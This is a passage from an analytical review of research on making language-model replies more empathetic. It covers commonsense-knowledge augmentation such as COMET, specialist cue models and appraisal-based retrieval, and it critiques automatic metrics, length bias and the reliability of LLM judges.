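| Strategy reason only | 1.40 | 1.44 | 64% |
| None | 1.42 | 1.63 | Not applicable |

Choosing a strategy without describing the user's emotion made replies no more empathetic than having no plan, and it made them less coherent. The annotators' agreement was only fair, so the small gap between the top two rows may not be real. All four versions needed training, so a prompt with the same parts might produce different results.

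A model can also follow the plan too literally. When ChatGPT wrote conversations for *ESCoT* from a list of strategies, the strategies' names sometimes ended up in the supporter's lines. For "Homework Assignment", the supporter told someone who procrastinates, "As homework, I challenge you to try using the Pomodoro technique" (a method of working in short, timed sessions). For "Take Responsibility", it told a frightened person facing a criminal charge, "It's important to take responsibility for our actions". Hiding the plan from the user wouldn't fix these lines, because the label has already shaped the wording. Raters with counselling backgrounds still ranked conversations from this longer list of strategies highest, despite the occasional mechanical line.

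## Adding commonsense and emotional knowledge from outside the model

When a model infers an emotion or picks a strategy, it works only from the user's messages and its own training. Qian and colleagues argue that a supportive reply needs more. They cite evidence that human listeners' replies in EmpatheticDialogues share almost no content words with the earlier conversation, which suggests that the listeners draw on general knowledge about people. For example, a friend of the dog owner would know without asking that grief makes it hard to sit through a day of meetings.

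Several systems try to supply such knowledge from outside the model, usually as extra text in the prompt.

### From one message to five inferences

The most common source is ATOMIC, a knowledge base of everyday events. Each entry consists of an event, a type of relation and an inference. Because no list of events could cover everything users say, researchers trained a smaller language model, COMET, on ATOMIC's entries. COMET can produce inferences for events that ATOMIC doesn't contain.

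Qian and colleagues give COMET the dialogue, C, once for each of five relations: intent, need, want, effect and reaction. They join the five outputs end to end and add them to the dialogue:

K_r = COMET(C, r), for each relation r

K = K_intent ⊕ K_need ⊕ K_want ⊕ K_effect ⊕ K_react

C′ = C + K

The chat model then writes its reply, Y, with probability P(Y | T, G, C′), where T is the task definition and G is the guideline from the usual template.

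The inferences below are made-up examples in COMET's short style, based on the message "My dog died on Sunday and I can't face work tomorrow."

**Illustration: five relations for one message**

| Relation | Question it answers | Inference | Use in a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Why is the person doing this? | "to avoid colleagues" | May explain the dread, but the user hasn't said so |
| Need | What had to be true first? | "to have a dog" | None |
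| Want | What would they like next? | "to stay at home" | Supports suggesting a day off |
| Effect | What happens to them? | "cries" | Little, unless the user mentions it |
| Reaction | How do they feel? | "sad" | Little, because the message already makes it obvious |

The "need" inference is true but useless, because losing a dog already implies having had one. COMET still returns an inference for every relation, and all of them go into the prompt.

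Qian and colleagues give the example of the man whose dream girl seemed to like someone else. COMET inferred that he wanted to "talk to her". With this inference, ChatGPT's reply described "a tough situation", approved of his plan to talk to her, and expressed hope that he would find "some clarity and peace of mind". The plain reply had also approved of the plan, and the man had already said he would probably discuss it with her. The inference therefore added no new information, but the reply did gain some emotional content.

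Across the test set, adding the inferences made ChatGPT's replies more varied, with the share of distinct word pairs rising from 17.12% to 18.29%. It also made them less similar to the human listeners' replies. BLEU for sequences of up to two words fell from 6.19 to 5.31, and BERTScore fell slightly, from 0.8733 to 0.8703. Readers still generally preferred the replies with inferences to the plain ones.

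Other systems add different material:

| Kind of knowledge | Example of what enters the prompt | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The supporter's aims and feelings | "to comfort" | ChatGPT, following examples labelled by COMET |
| Emotion and cause cues | "passed away", with a list of likely emotions | A small model trained on EmpatheticDialogues |
| Lexical features | "Home is related to guardian" | Databases about words |
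| Replies based on appraisal theory | A complete reply from another dialogue | ChatGPT |
| Acquired guidance | "acknowledge the user's frustration" | Practice conversations with simulated users |

### What the supporter wants and feels

COMET's inferences in this pipeline describe only the user. *Reasoning before Responding* (Fu, Inoue and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can produce weak empathy, because a supporter's aim often differs from the user's. In the paper's example, a user has lost a job and COMET infers that they want a new one. A reply based on that inference is "I wish I can give you a new job." A person would more likely want to know what happened and ask whether it came "out of the blue".

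Their system adds the supporter's side in four steps:

1. Retrieve training conversations that resemble the user's.
2. Use COMET to label each one with the user's wants and reactions, and with the intention and reaction behind the human listener's reply.
3. Use COMET to infer the new user's wants and reactions.
4. Have ChatGPT follow the labelled examples to work out its own intention and reaction, then write a reply of up to 30 words.

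The comparison was ChatGPT with the same example conversations but no labels. Classifiers scored the replies on the EPITOME components and on their fit with the dataset's emotion label. These are the results with two examples in the prompt:

| | One message: examples only | One message: with inferences | Several turns: examples only | Several turns: with inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the emotion label | 6.0% | 28.0% | 8.3% | 19.9% |
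| Emotional reaction | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Interpretation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Exploration | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The replies expressed more concern and, when the user had sent a single message, asked far more questions. Interpretation stayed near zero. The gains were smaller in longer conversations, which Fu and colleagues attribute to COMET's training on single events rather than dialogues.

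Crowdworkers who compared the single-message replies chose those with inferences as more empathetic (50.7% to 36.0%) and more informative (51.3% to 37.3%). The two kinds of reply were nearly tied on coherence (42.7% to 42.0%).

Adding inferences to the prompt often led ChatGPT to give advice. One user was scared of bugs and had found one in their hair. When the prompt contained only examples, ChatGPT wrote, "That's so scary! Did you manage to get it out?" When the prompt also included the inference that the user wanted "to get rid of bugs", it suggested bug spray or a hat. It also wrote "I know how you feel", which a model can't truthfully say. In another case, the inferences stopped ChatGPT from lecturing. A user was sad about a newborn who had died because her parents didn't believe in doctors. ChatGPT advised trusting medical professionals when it had no inferences, but offered to listen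 when they were added.

The higher scores are hard to attribute to COMET alone, because the fuller prompt also told ChatGPT that it was the user's friend and instructed it to work out its own intention and reaction before replying. Those instructions could raise the scores by themselves, and the experiment included no prompt that had them without COMET's phrases.

### Cues from a small specialist model

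Small models trained on EmpatheticDialogues write poor replies, but they can be better than a chat model at choosing among the dataset's 32 emotion labels. In *Enhancing Empathetic Response Generation by Augmenting LLMs with Small-scale Empathetic Models*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2024) present HEF, a system that uses one of these small models to give a chat model two kinds of cue.

The first cue is a shortlist of emotions. The small model's top choice is right only 42% of the time, but its top 20 include the correct label 97% of the time. The prompt instructs ChatGPT to consider those 20 first and then the other 12. The second cue is a word that the small model weighted heavily when it predicted the emotion. HEF uses this word as a sign of what caused the emotion.

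| Prompt | ChatGPT's accuracy on 32 emotions |
|---|---|
| Plain | 37.90% |
| Cause word only | 38.66% |
| Shortlist only | 45.44% |
| Both | 45.63% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the shortlist. ChatGPT with the shortlist also beat the small model, so each seems to provide some information the other lacks. However, some of the small model's contribution may just reflect how crowdworkers used the overlapping labels, which wouldn't benefit a user.

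GPT-4 compared replies to 100 dialogues for empathy and preferred HEF's in 86 and the other reply in one. The margin was much narrower when the chat model was Mistral-7B (48 to 40). GPT-4's judgments are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Adding the cause word to the shortlist raised accuracy by only 0.19 points, yet GPT-4 judged the replies with both cues more empathetic by 77 to 7.

The printed replies differ modestly. A user wrote that they always felt sad when thinking about their dad, who had died a few years before. The plain reply said it was normal "to still feel sad years later". The reply with cues said it was normal to feel sad when thinking about him, and added, "If you ever need to talk, I'm here for you." Yang and colleagues attribute the offer of comfort to the cue "passed away". But the offer would suit almost any sad message, and only the plain reply mentioned how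 long ago the death was.

### Emotional words and their associations

A simpler approach is to look up individual words. Zhu tested two resources on small open models. One is a lexicon that scores each word for valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how stirring it is) and dominance (how much control it suggests). The other is ConceptNet, a database of links between concepts.

To find the most emotional words, Zhu's system measures how far each one is from a calm, neutral word, with valence V and arousal A on a scale from 0 to 1:

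intensity = √((V − ½)² + (A/2)²)

It then rescales the results. For example, with made-up scores, "terrified" at V = 0.1 and A = 0.8 gets √(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.57, while "table" at V = 0.5 and A = 0.2 gets 0.1. The system keeps five words that are intense and relevant and can add a ConceptNet link for each.

For a user who had just ended an eight-year relationship, the five words were "feel", "world", "home", "distant" and "together". ConceptNet supplied the relations home "is related to guardian" and world "is related to dreaming", neither of which would help anyone write a reply.

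| Added to the prompt (Mistral-Nemo) | Emotion accuracy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.99% | 22.6% |
| Emotional words | 34.58% | 23.1% |
| ConceptNet links | 36.04% | 26.3% |
| Both | 35.26% | 30.7% |
| COMET's reactions | 33.49% | 21.1% |
| COMET's intents | 33.51% | 21.5% |

The word features made replies more varied but barely improved emotion recognition. With COMET's reactions and intents, accuracy was slightly below the baseline. None of these additions improved accuracy on the other two models Zhu tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. No people rated the replies, so the greater variety could have come from irrelevant associations.

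### A library of replies built on appraisal theory

Appraisal theory holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event as well as on the event itself. Two people whose dogs die in surgery may feel differently if only one of them thinks they should have refused the operation. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *APTNESS*, used this theory to organize a large library of replies. They had ChatGPT list factors that produce each of 23 emotions, then describe situations containing those factors, and finally write short dialogues about the situations. This produced 230 factors, 2,415 situations and 9,663 dialogues.

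The chat model first drafts a reply. The system then searches the library for replies similar to the draft and prompts the model again with both the draft and the retrieved replies. The example-dialogue retrieval described earlier searched for similar users instead. If the model misreads the user in its draft, the search will tend to retrieve replies with the same misreading.

The full version also predicts suitable support strategies and puts their definitions in the prompt. GPT-4 scored replies in 30 short dialogues on a scale from 1 to 7. The three figures in each cell are for the plain reply, the reply with retrieval, and the reply with retrieval and strategies.

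| Model | Empathy | Quality of suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 5.56 → 6.08 → 6.22 | 4.53 → 4.10 → 4.39 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.72 → 6.22 → 6.28 | 3.87 → 2.13 → 2.28 |
| ChatGPT | 5.20 → 5.94 → 6.19 | 2.90 → 3.12 → 3.51 |

Retrieval raised empathy for all three models and accounted for most of the total gain. Both Llama models gave worse suggestions with it. Hu and colleagues think this may be because the retrieved replies discouraged preaching. Strategies didn't always help. When ChatGPT predicted its own strategies on ten longer dialogues, they lowered its empathy score from 6.08 to 5.85.

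One user complained about a neighbour who played talk radio at full volume every morning. Llama2's plain reply acknowledged the frustration and then gave a numbered list of advice: talk to the neighbour, use earplugs, contact the building's management. With retrieval, it gave the same advice in ordinary sentences. The full version opened with "Oh no, that's really frustrating". The style of the reply changed far more than its content with retrieval, but some of that change may have come from the second prompt, which asked for a compassionate and concise response, and from the chance to revise a draft.

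### When the knowledge is noise

Outside knowledge is often wrong or irrelevant. Fu and colleagues checked COMET on 60 samples from EmpatheticDialogues and accepted 51 of its intents and 46 of its reactions. For a listener who said "very sad really", COMET returned two contradictory intents, "to be sad" and "to be happy".

A plausible but wrong inference can harm a reply more than an obviously wrong one. One user felt grateful for their family "due to an incident with my friend". COMET inferred that the user wanted to make amends, and ChatGPT offered to help with "making amends with your friend". Nothing in the message suggests that the user had done anything wrong. Without COMET's inference, ChatGPT asked what had happened.

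COMET can also produce opposite inferences about the same man. Fu and colleagues gave it only his opening message about the dream girl, and its inferences included that he wanted "to find a new girlfriend". ChatGPT's reply to him included "Maybe it's time to move on". Qian and colleagues also gave COMET his later messages, and it inferred that he wanted to talk to her.

Adding more material to the prompt also adds noise. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of cause words from one to 15, ChatGPT's emotion accuracy fell from 38.66% to 37.84%, slightly below its accuracy with the plain prompt.

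Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TOOL-ED*, object to consulting a knowledge base on every turn, since a message like "Hi" needs no analysis. They make COMET a tool the model can call when it chooses. To call it, the model writes the tool's name and the text to send, receives COMET's inferences, and then writes its reply.

To teach this, Cao and colleagues had LLaMA3-70B mark the turns in EmpatheticDialogues where outside knowledge would help. They then kept a tool call only if COMET's output was closely related to the human listener's reply. Calls remained in about 26% of cases. They fine-tuned two models on the resulting data.

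| Version | Qwen1.5-14B: BLEU, up to two words | Qwen1.5-14B: BERTScore | Vicuna-7B: BLEU, up to two words | Vicuna-7B: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no COMET | 3.49 | 0.8456 | 4.12 | 0.8522 |
| COMET on every turn | 3.77 | 0.8473 | 2.99 | 0.8455 |
| Fine-tuned, no COMET | 8.83 | 0.8760 | 8.79 | 0.8723 |
| Fine-tuned to call COMET | 9.61 | 0.8765 | 9.03 | 0.8755 |

Cao and colleagues compare the second and fourth rows and conclude that choosing when to request inferences reduces noise. But the every-turn version appears to have had no fine-tuning, so it should be compared with the first row instead. Compared that way, adding inferences at every turn helped the larger model a little and hurt the smaller one. The third row shows that most of the later improvement came from training on the dataset's own replies.

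Their human evaluation is better evidence for the tool. Three researchers in emotional dialogue compared replies from the two fine-tuned versions in 100 conversations. On empathy, they preferred the version that could call COMET by 61.3% to 6.0% with Qwen and 72.3% to 5.3% with Vicuna.

Choosing calls by how well they match a human reply also copies that reply's faults. In one training example, a user says job interviews make them "sweat bullets". COMET returns "to get a job" and "nervous", and the listener replies, "Don't be nervous. Just be prepared." The inference is correct and relevant, but the listener's reply dismisses the feeling it identifies.

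The 2026 models in Baldo and colleagues' therapy experiment could use tools without special training, so a developer could now offer COMET to a chat model through the prompt alone. We can't tell from Cao and colleagues' experiment whether such a model would call COMET at the right times.

### Does the model lack this knowledge?

Qian and colleagues say they use ATOMIC because it contains knowledge that pre-trained language models don't readily have. They also say that the inferences "stimulate" relevant knowledge the model already holds, which is hard to reconcile with the first reason. If the second reason is right, an inference such as "the user wants comfort" helps the model use knowledge it already has, and a plain instruction to consider what the user wants might work as well.

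Some of the evidence favours the second account. In *APTNESS*, ChatGPT scored higher for empathy when it could read replies from a library it had written itself, so the library can hardly have supplied knowledge it lacked. Cao and colleagues replaced COMET with another knowledge generator, CICERO, after training, and the automatic scores barely changed (Qwen's BERTScore was 0.8765 with one and 0.8766 with the other). They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the particular inferences don't matter much.

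*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, with a system that builds its own store of knowledge through practice conversations with simulated users. Each entry pairs a type of moment in a conversation with advice for handling it. For a user who is defensive and impatient with questions, the advice in one entry is to avoid "excessive empathy framing or repeated questioning" and give a short reply that acknowledges the frustration.

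On each turn, the system keeps up to three guesses about what the user needs and weights each by how well it predicts the user's latest message. It retrieves five entries that fit the conversation and these guesses, writes four candidate replies, and simulates how the user would answer each reply under each guess. It then uses two scores to choose which candidate, c, to send. U(c) measures how much the simulated answers differ between guesses, so when it is high, the user's real answer should reveal what they need. K(c) measures how closely the candidate matches stored knowledge.

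During practice, choose the highest U(c) − K(c)

In use, choose the highest K(c) + U(c)

During practice, the system therefore tries unfamiliar replies that it can learn from, and afterwards it uses well-supported ones. It writes new entries only during practice, and the model's weights never change. The simulations take a lot of computation because each turn requires 36 short answers.

Xu and colleagues then removed the stored entries, or replaced the matching entries with random ones. The model was Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025. DeepSeek-V3 played three kinds of users and tracked their emotional state, which started at 40 out of 100. The table shows the final scores.

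| Version | Avoidant users | Passive users | Negative users | All dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 73.7 | 71.6 | 50.3 | 63.4 |
| Full system without entries | 85.8 | 78.1 | 55.5 | 70.5 |
| Random entries | 92.3 | 94.7 | 52.8 | 76.3 |
| Matching entries | 88.4 | 95.0 | 69.4 | 82.9 |

Random entries produced a gain of 5.8 points, nearly half the 12.4-point gain from matching entries. With avoidant and passive users, random entries worked about as well as matching ones or slightly better. For these users, almost any reminder of how to handle an emotional conversation seems to have been enough.

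By contrast, with negative users, who criticize replies and reject help, random entries did slightly worse than none, while matching ones raised the score by almost 14 points. Advice to explore someone's feelings could easily backfire with a person who has just complained about being questioned. Xu and colleagues conclude that the improvement doesn't simply come from a longer prompt, and for this group they are right. But the random entries were also advice about emotional conversations, so the test doesn't show what a single fixed reminder would achieve.

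The size of these gains also depends on which model simulates the user. With a different chat model, Seed-36B, the full system beat the plain prompt by 13.8 points when DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user and by 5.7 when Claude Opus 4.6 did. Human annotators, who didn't know which system produced which conversation, preferred the full system to the plain prompt 65% of the time on average. The figure ranged from 45% to 80% across four combinations of model and dataset, with only 40 pairs in each.

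Zhu's thesis contains a clearer case of new information. Adding what Zhu calls "COMET-Situation" raised Mistral-Nemo's emotion accuracy from 33.99% to 40.08%, far more than any word feature or COMET inference did. Despite the name, it is probably the description that each speaker in EmpatheticDialogues wrote before the conversation, since the system has to change "I" and "my" to the third person. For the user whose relationship had ended, it included that they felt "so empty", which they hadn't said in the dialogue.

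A second dataset had no descriptions of users' situations, so Zhu's system used the most similar ones from EmpatheticDialogues. Mistral-Nemo barely improved (27.31% to 27.43%), and Phi-3.5-mini fell from 29.56% to 19.35%. Other people's descriptions did not replace the user's own, which a support service could collect by asking people to describe their situation before the chat starts, as ESConv's survey did.

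## The three techniques compared on one model, and what the scores miss

Most of the experiments described so far tested one technique at a time, with different models, baselines and readers, so their results don't show which technique works best. Qian and colleagues tested three on the same conversations and the same model, the ChatGPT of 2023 (gpt-3.5-turbo): similar example dialogues, two-stage generation, and commonsense inferences from COMET. Readers preferred the replies from two of the techniques to those from the plain prompt, but the plain prompt's replies did better on some of the automatic scores.

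### The preference test

Three annotators judged replies to 100 conversations from EmpatheticDialogues. Each comparison paired a reply written with one technique with a reply to the plain prompt, in random order, and the annotators chose the more empathetic one or called a tie. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 300, or three judgments per conversation.

| Technique | Preferred to the plain reply | Tie | Plain reply preferred |
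|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 79 (26.3%) | 145 | 76 (25.3%) |
| Two-stage generation | 178 (59.3%) | 70 | 52 (17.3%) |
| COMET's inferences | 125 (41.7%) | 102 | 73 (24.3%) |

Similar examples led by only three judgments. If the annotators had chosen at random in the 155 judgments that weren't ties, the gap between wins and losses would have had a standard deviation of √155, or about 12, so a gap of three is well within chance. The caption of the results table gives p < 0.01 without naming the comparisons it covers, but that value can't apply to this one.

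The gap of 126 judgments for two-stage generation is more than eight standard deviations, and the gap of 52 for COMET's inferences is nearly four. Both figures overstate the certainty, because three judgments of the same conversation aren't independent. At the extreme, if all three annotators always agreed, the test would have only 100 separate results, and the gaps would shrink to 4.8 and 2.1 standard deviations. Even then, the advantage of two-stage generation is clear, while the advantage of COMET's inferences looks likely but less certain.

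Two-stage generation had the larger lead over the plain prompt, which suggests that readers would also prefer it to COMET's inferences, but the annotators never compared the techniques with one another.

The baseline is also somewhat uncertain. It appears to be the prompt without examples, as in the paper's automatic scores, but when Qian and colleagues compared ChatGPT with older systems, they gave it five random examples. If they used that version here too, the tie would mean that similar examples are no better than random ones, not that examples add nothing.

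The choice of model mattered more than any of these prompts. In the comparison with older systems, annotators found ChatGPT more empathetic than the small chatbot Blender by 74.7% to 7.7%.

### One conversation, four replies

The paper's main example is the man whose dream girl seems to like someone else and who plans to talk to her when she returns from abroad. The table compares ChatGPT's four replies to him.

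| Prompt | Names his sadness? | Advice | Detail from his messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | Communicate his feelings and be honest with her | His plan, in general terms | 24 |
| Similar examples | No | Communicate his feelings, and focus on things that make him happy | His plan, in general terms | 35 |
| Two-stage | Yes ("feeling sad") | None | She is abroad and will return | 48 |
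| COMET's inferences | No ("a tough situation") | None | He plans to talk to her when she returns | 39 |

The reply written with similar examples replaces the plain reply's expression of goodwill, "I hope everything works out for you", with extra advice.

The two-stage reply is the only one that names his sadness or asks a question. The reply with COMET's inferences falls between the two-stage and plain replies because it acknowledges a difficult situation but not what he said he felt.

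I find the two-stage reply the most empathetic of the four, although its line "It can be tough to navigate these kinds of situations" would suit almost any problem. It differs from the plain reply in several ways, so if readers preferred it, we couldn't tell whether they valued the named emotion, the detail, the question or just the extra words.

### Why the overlap scores fell

The table shows each technique's lead in the empathy test beside its automatic scores. The lead is the percentage of judgments that favoured the technique minus the percentage that favoured the plain prompt.

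| Prompt | Lead on empathy | BLEU, up to two words | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 6.19 | 0.8679 | 0.8791 | 17.12% |
| Similar examples | +1 | 7.07 | 0.8712 | 0.8804 | 19.26% |
| COMET's inferences | +17 | 5.31 | 0.8632 | 0.8778 | 18.29% |
| Two-stage | +42 | 4.99 | 0.8575 | 0.8772 | 16.90% |

A developer who relied on BLEU would choose prompting with similar examples, which readers didn't prefer to the plain prompt, and reject two-stage generation, which readers preferred by far the most. Qian and colleagues explain that extra thought or information can make a reply's wording less like the human listener's even when people like the result.

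BLEU makes this likely because it measures matches with the listener's line as a share of the words and word pairs in the model's reply. Suppose a 24-word reply shares six words with the listener's line and a 48-word reply shares eight. The longer reply matches more words, but its share of matching words is 17%, compared with 25% for the shorter one. BLEU penalizes replies that are too short but has no separate reward for useful additions.

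BERTScore precision measures how well the words in the model's reply match the reference, and recall measures how well the reply covers the words in the reference. With two-stage generation, precision fell by 0.0104 and recall by only 0.0019. The replies apparently covered nearly as much of what the listeners had written, but added other material.

Differing from the listeners' replies would be a fault only if those replies were the best ones possible. In *EmPO*, Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) had people who had studied psychology or social work rate replies to conversations from EmpatheticDialogues. The raters generally scored the original listeners' replies lower than those of Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The researchers left out word-overlap scores because their early tests had found no correlation with perceived quality, and good replies from GPT-4 and Claude had scored poorly.

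### Diversity scores and reply length

Two-stage generation also slightly lowered the share of distinct word pairs (Distinct-2), but this may not mean the replies were less varied. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed that Distinct scores fall as texts get longer, even when the words come from the same distribution. Each extra word adds to the total, but raises the distinct count only if it hasn't appeared before. Psychologists who used the ratio of distinct to total words to assess children's language had already found that it dropped as a child spoke more.

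Liu and colleagues correct for length by dividing the number of distinct words, N, by the number one would expect in a text of C words:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

V is the size of the vocabulary, and the formula assumes every word in it is equally likely. Suppose V is 1,000. One set of replies has 300 distinct words out of 1,000, and a longer set has 500 out of 2,000. The ordinary scores are 0.30 and 0.25, so the shorter set looks more varied. The corrected scores are 0.47 and 0.58, so the longer set does. In tests on ten methods for generating dialogue, the corrected score also correlated slightly better with people's judgments of variety (0.70 versus 0.67 on one dataset, and 0.60 versus 0.56 on the other).

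The fall in Distinct-2 from 17.12% to 16.90% is so small that longer replies could explain all of it. Length is less likely to explain the rise with COMET's inferences, because those replies were longer than the plain ones in all three of the paper's printed examples. The diversity figures in earlier sections need the same caution wherever a technique may have changed reply length.

*Diverse, not Short* (2025) notes that most diversity measures favour shorter outputs, and its own measure compares each text only with others of the same length. Many researchers still use diversity scores without correcting for length, as Qi (2026) does in *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation*.

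### Did readers just prefer longer replies?

Length could also explain some of the human preferences. Across the three printed conversations, the plain replies average 24 words, those with similar examples 31, those from two-stage generation 39, and those with COMET's inferences 40. The drop in BERTScore precision suggests that two-stage replies contained extra material across the whole test set too. The two-stage replies also had their widest lead on informativeness (64.7% to 12.7%) rather than empathy, which would make sense if the annotators were responding partly to the amount of text.

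Length doesn't explain the whole ranking. In the printed conversations, replies with COMET's inferences were as long as the two-stage ones, yet their lead on empathy in the full test was less than half as large. Adding similar examples also lengthened the printed replies but barely improved results in the test. This evidence is inconclusive because the lengths come from only three hand-picked conversations.

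Sotolar and colleagues tested length more directly. They ran Zephyr-7B normally, then with a prompt suggesting shorter messages and a limit on output length. These changes cut the average reply from 152 characters to 75, close to the human listeners' 65. Raters scored the replies from 0 to 100 on four qualities. The table shows the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

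| Quality | Normal model over human listeners | Shortened model over human listeners | Normal model over shortened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the emotion | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Fit with the situation | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Naturalness | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Wish to continue the conversation | 0.47 | 0 | 0.45 |

Shortening the replies removed more than half of the model's advantage over people on every quality, and eliminated it on one. Most of the paper's comparisons lost statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The output limit may also have cut some replies off mid-sentence, which would lower their ratings for a reason other than length.

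A similar problem affects *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, a survey about health advice. Participants rated an AI's answer to a patient's question as more empathetic than a human's, but the AI's answer was also much longer and more structured. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell from their data whether the higher rating came from the answer's empathy or from its length and structure.

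Sotolar and colleagues chose rating scales over side-by-side comparisons because they expected people to pick the longer of two similar replies. Qian and colleagues used side-by-side comparisons, so their test was more exposed to this bias.

Still, a reader may have good reason to prefer a longer reply, since it takes words to name someone's sadness, mention that the woman is abroad and ask a question. To test whether the technique adds anything beyond length, a researcher could ask for the same length under every prompt. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* has a suitable instruction for a more empathetic reply, with an average of 28 words and a maximum of 97.

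### How well people and models judge empathy

Since the automatic scores are so unreliable, the case for two-stage generation rests on the judgments of the three annotators. Qian and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), differences between raters accounted for more of the variation in ratings than differences between texts (27% against 22% for cognitive empathy, and 32% against 19% for emotional empathy). A side-by-side test cancels out some of this variation, because a generous annotator is generous to both replies, but it leaves differences in taste. With only three annotators, one who likes replies that ask questions could noticeably shift the result.

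Qian and colleagues also had GPT-4 make the same comparisons. Its choices correlated with the annotators' at 0.485 for empathy, 0.467 for coherence and 0.397 for informativeness (Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 is perfect). The researchers see this as a sign that models could stand in for human evaluators. A correlation of 0.485 is well above chance but leaves plenty of disagreement. Without a figure for how closely the annotators agreed with one another, it is hard to tell whether GPT-4 did well.

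*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) provides that kind of benchmark. Three experts in communication, crowdworkers and three language models judged 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, on 21 questions. The prompt for the models included guidance on empathic communication and three examples scored by experts. The table gives weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human groups on some of the questions.

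| What the raters judged | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of feelings (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

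Across all 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini. For the experts and the crowd, the paper reports 0.33 in its results but 0.20 in its discussion. Gemini's figures are slightly inflated because its ratings were compared with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models judge reliably where experts do, which is mostly where the text has visible markers such as a question or advice. Whether a reply shows understanding is harder to agree on. Gemini was also poor at spotting replies that dismissed someone's feelings.

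The EmpatheticDialogues question is closest to the one in the preference test, which defined empathy partly as showing an understanding of the user's feelings and experiences. Gemini agreed only modestly with the experts on it, and no better than chance with the crowdworkers (0.00). The experts' answers also overlapped heavily with their answers about relevance and fluency, so a high empathy score may partly reflect a generally good reply.

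An earlier comparison was less favourable to model judges. In *Talk, Listen, Connect* (2024), GPT-4o gave higher empathy scores than people did. Its scores had almost no correlation with theirs for cognitive empathy (0.019) and a correlation of 0.35 for affective empathy. The worked examples in the later study's prompt may explain some of the difference, as may the choice of human raters.

Experts aren't necessarily the right standard either. In one conversation in Kumar and colleagues' data, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive, but one crowdworker counted it as validating emotions. Crowdworkers gave higher scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. But one dataset also had ratings from the people who had sought support, and on six of nine questions the crowdworkers' scores were closer to those ratings than the experts' scores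 were. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers and the support seekers may both have been generous.

Reading a conversation may not be enough to predict how the user felt. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations from 109 office workers, who rated the AI's empathy themselves. A model that classified the empathy into five levels matched their ratings 48.7% of the time. The participants' explanations often drew on expectations they hadn't expressed in the conversation.

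A judge can also recognize empathic language accurately and still reward a bad reply. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, one of Kumar's co-authors, warns about over-validation, such as telling someone "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you" to avoid a hard truth.

People wrote all the replies in Kumar and colleagues' study, so the results don't show how well a model chooses between two replies by ChatGPT, which was GPT-4's task in the earlier test.

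### One score for several kinds of empathy

Annotators in the preference test gave a single judgment of empathy that covered both understanding the user and expressing that understanding appropriately. Two-stage generation could have won by improving either one.

Lahnala and colleagues give a reason to keep such components separate. One dataset in their training experiments defined six aspects of how people appraise a situation but combined them into a single rating. Training a model on another empathy task first never significantly improved its performance on tasks with this kind of summary label. It helped most often on tasks that labelled specific components, although gains were rare and losses more common overall.

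The experiments used small text classifiers, so they don't directly test chat models or human annotators. But they suggest that two measures called "empathy" may have little in common. A technique that wins on the single verdict used by Qian and colleagues might not score higher on EPITOME's interpretations, or make a user feel understood.

### Would the result hold on a newer model?

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on a current model. The closest studies tested the techniques separately. Chen and colleagues found slightly higher empathy ratings for two-stage replies than for plain ones, and Fu and colleagues found a preference for replies with COMET's inferences. Both effects are in the same direction as in the 2023 test, but neither study used a newer model.

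Recent work on the knowledge technique doesn't fill the gap. Qi uses the same five kinds of COMET inference, but in a specially trained system, and has a language model judge the replies. The main baseline is CEM, a small model from 2022. In the human test by Qian and colleagues, ChatGPT beat CEM on empathy by 89.3% to 1.3%, so an improvement over CEM is weak evidence of what the same knowledge would add to a modern chat model.

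The 2023 result shows that changing only the prompt can change which reply people prefer. Its lesson about BLEU should also apply to later models, because any useful addition that the human listener didn't make can lower the score.

The size of the preference is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on what the plain reply leaves out. If a 2026 model already names a user's sadness and asks about it, a separate first stage could even make the reply worse by adding an unnecessary sentence about feelings.

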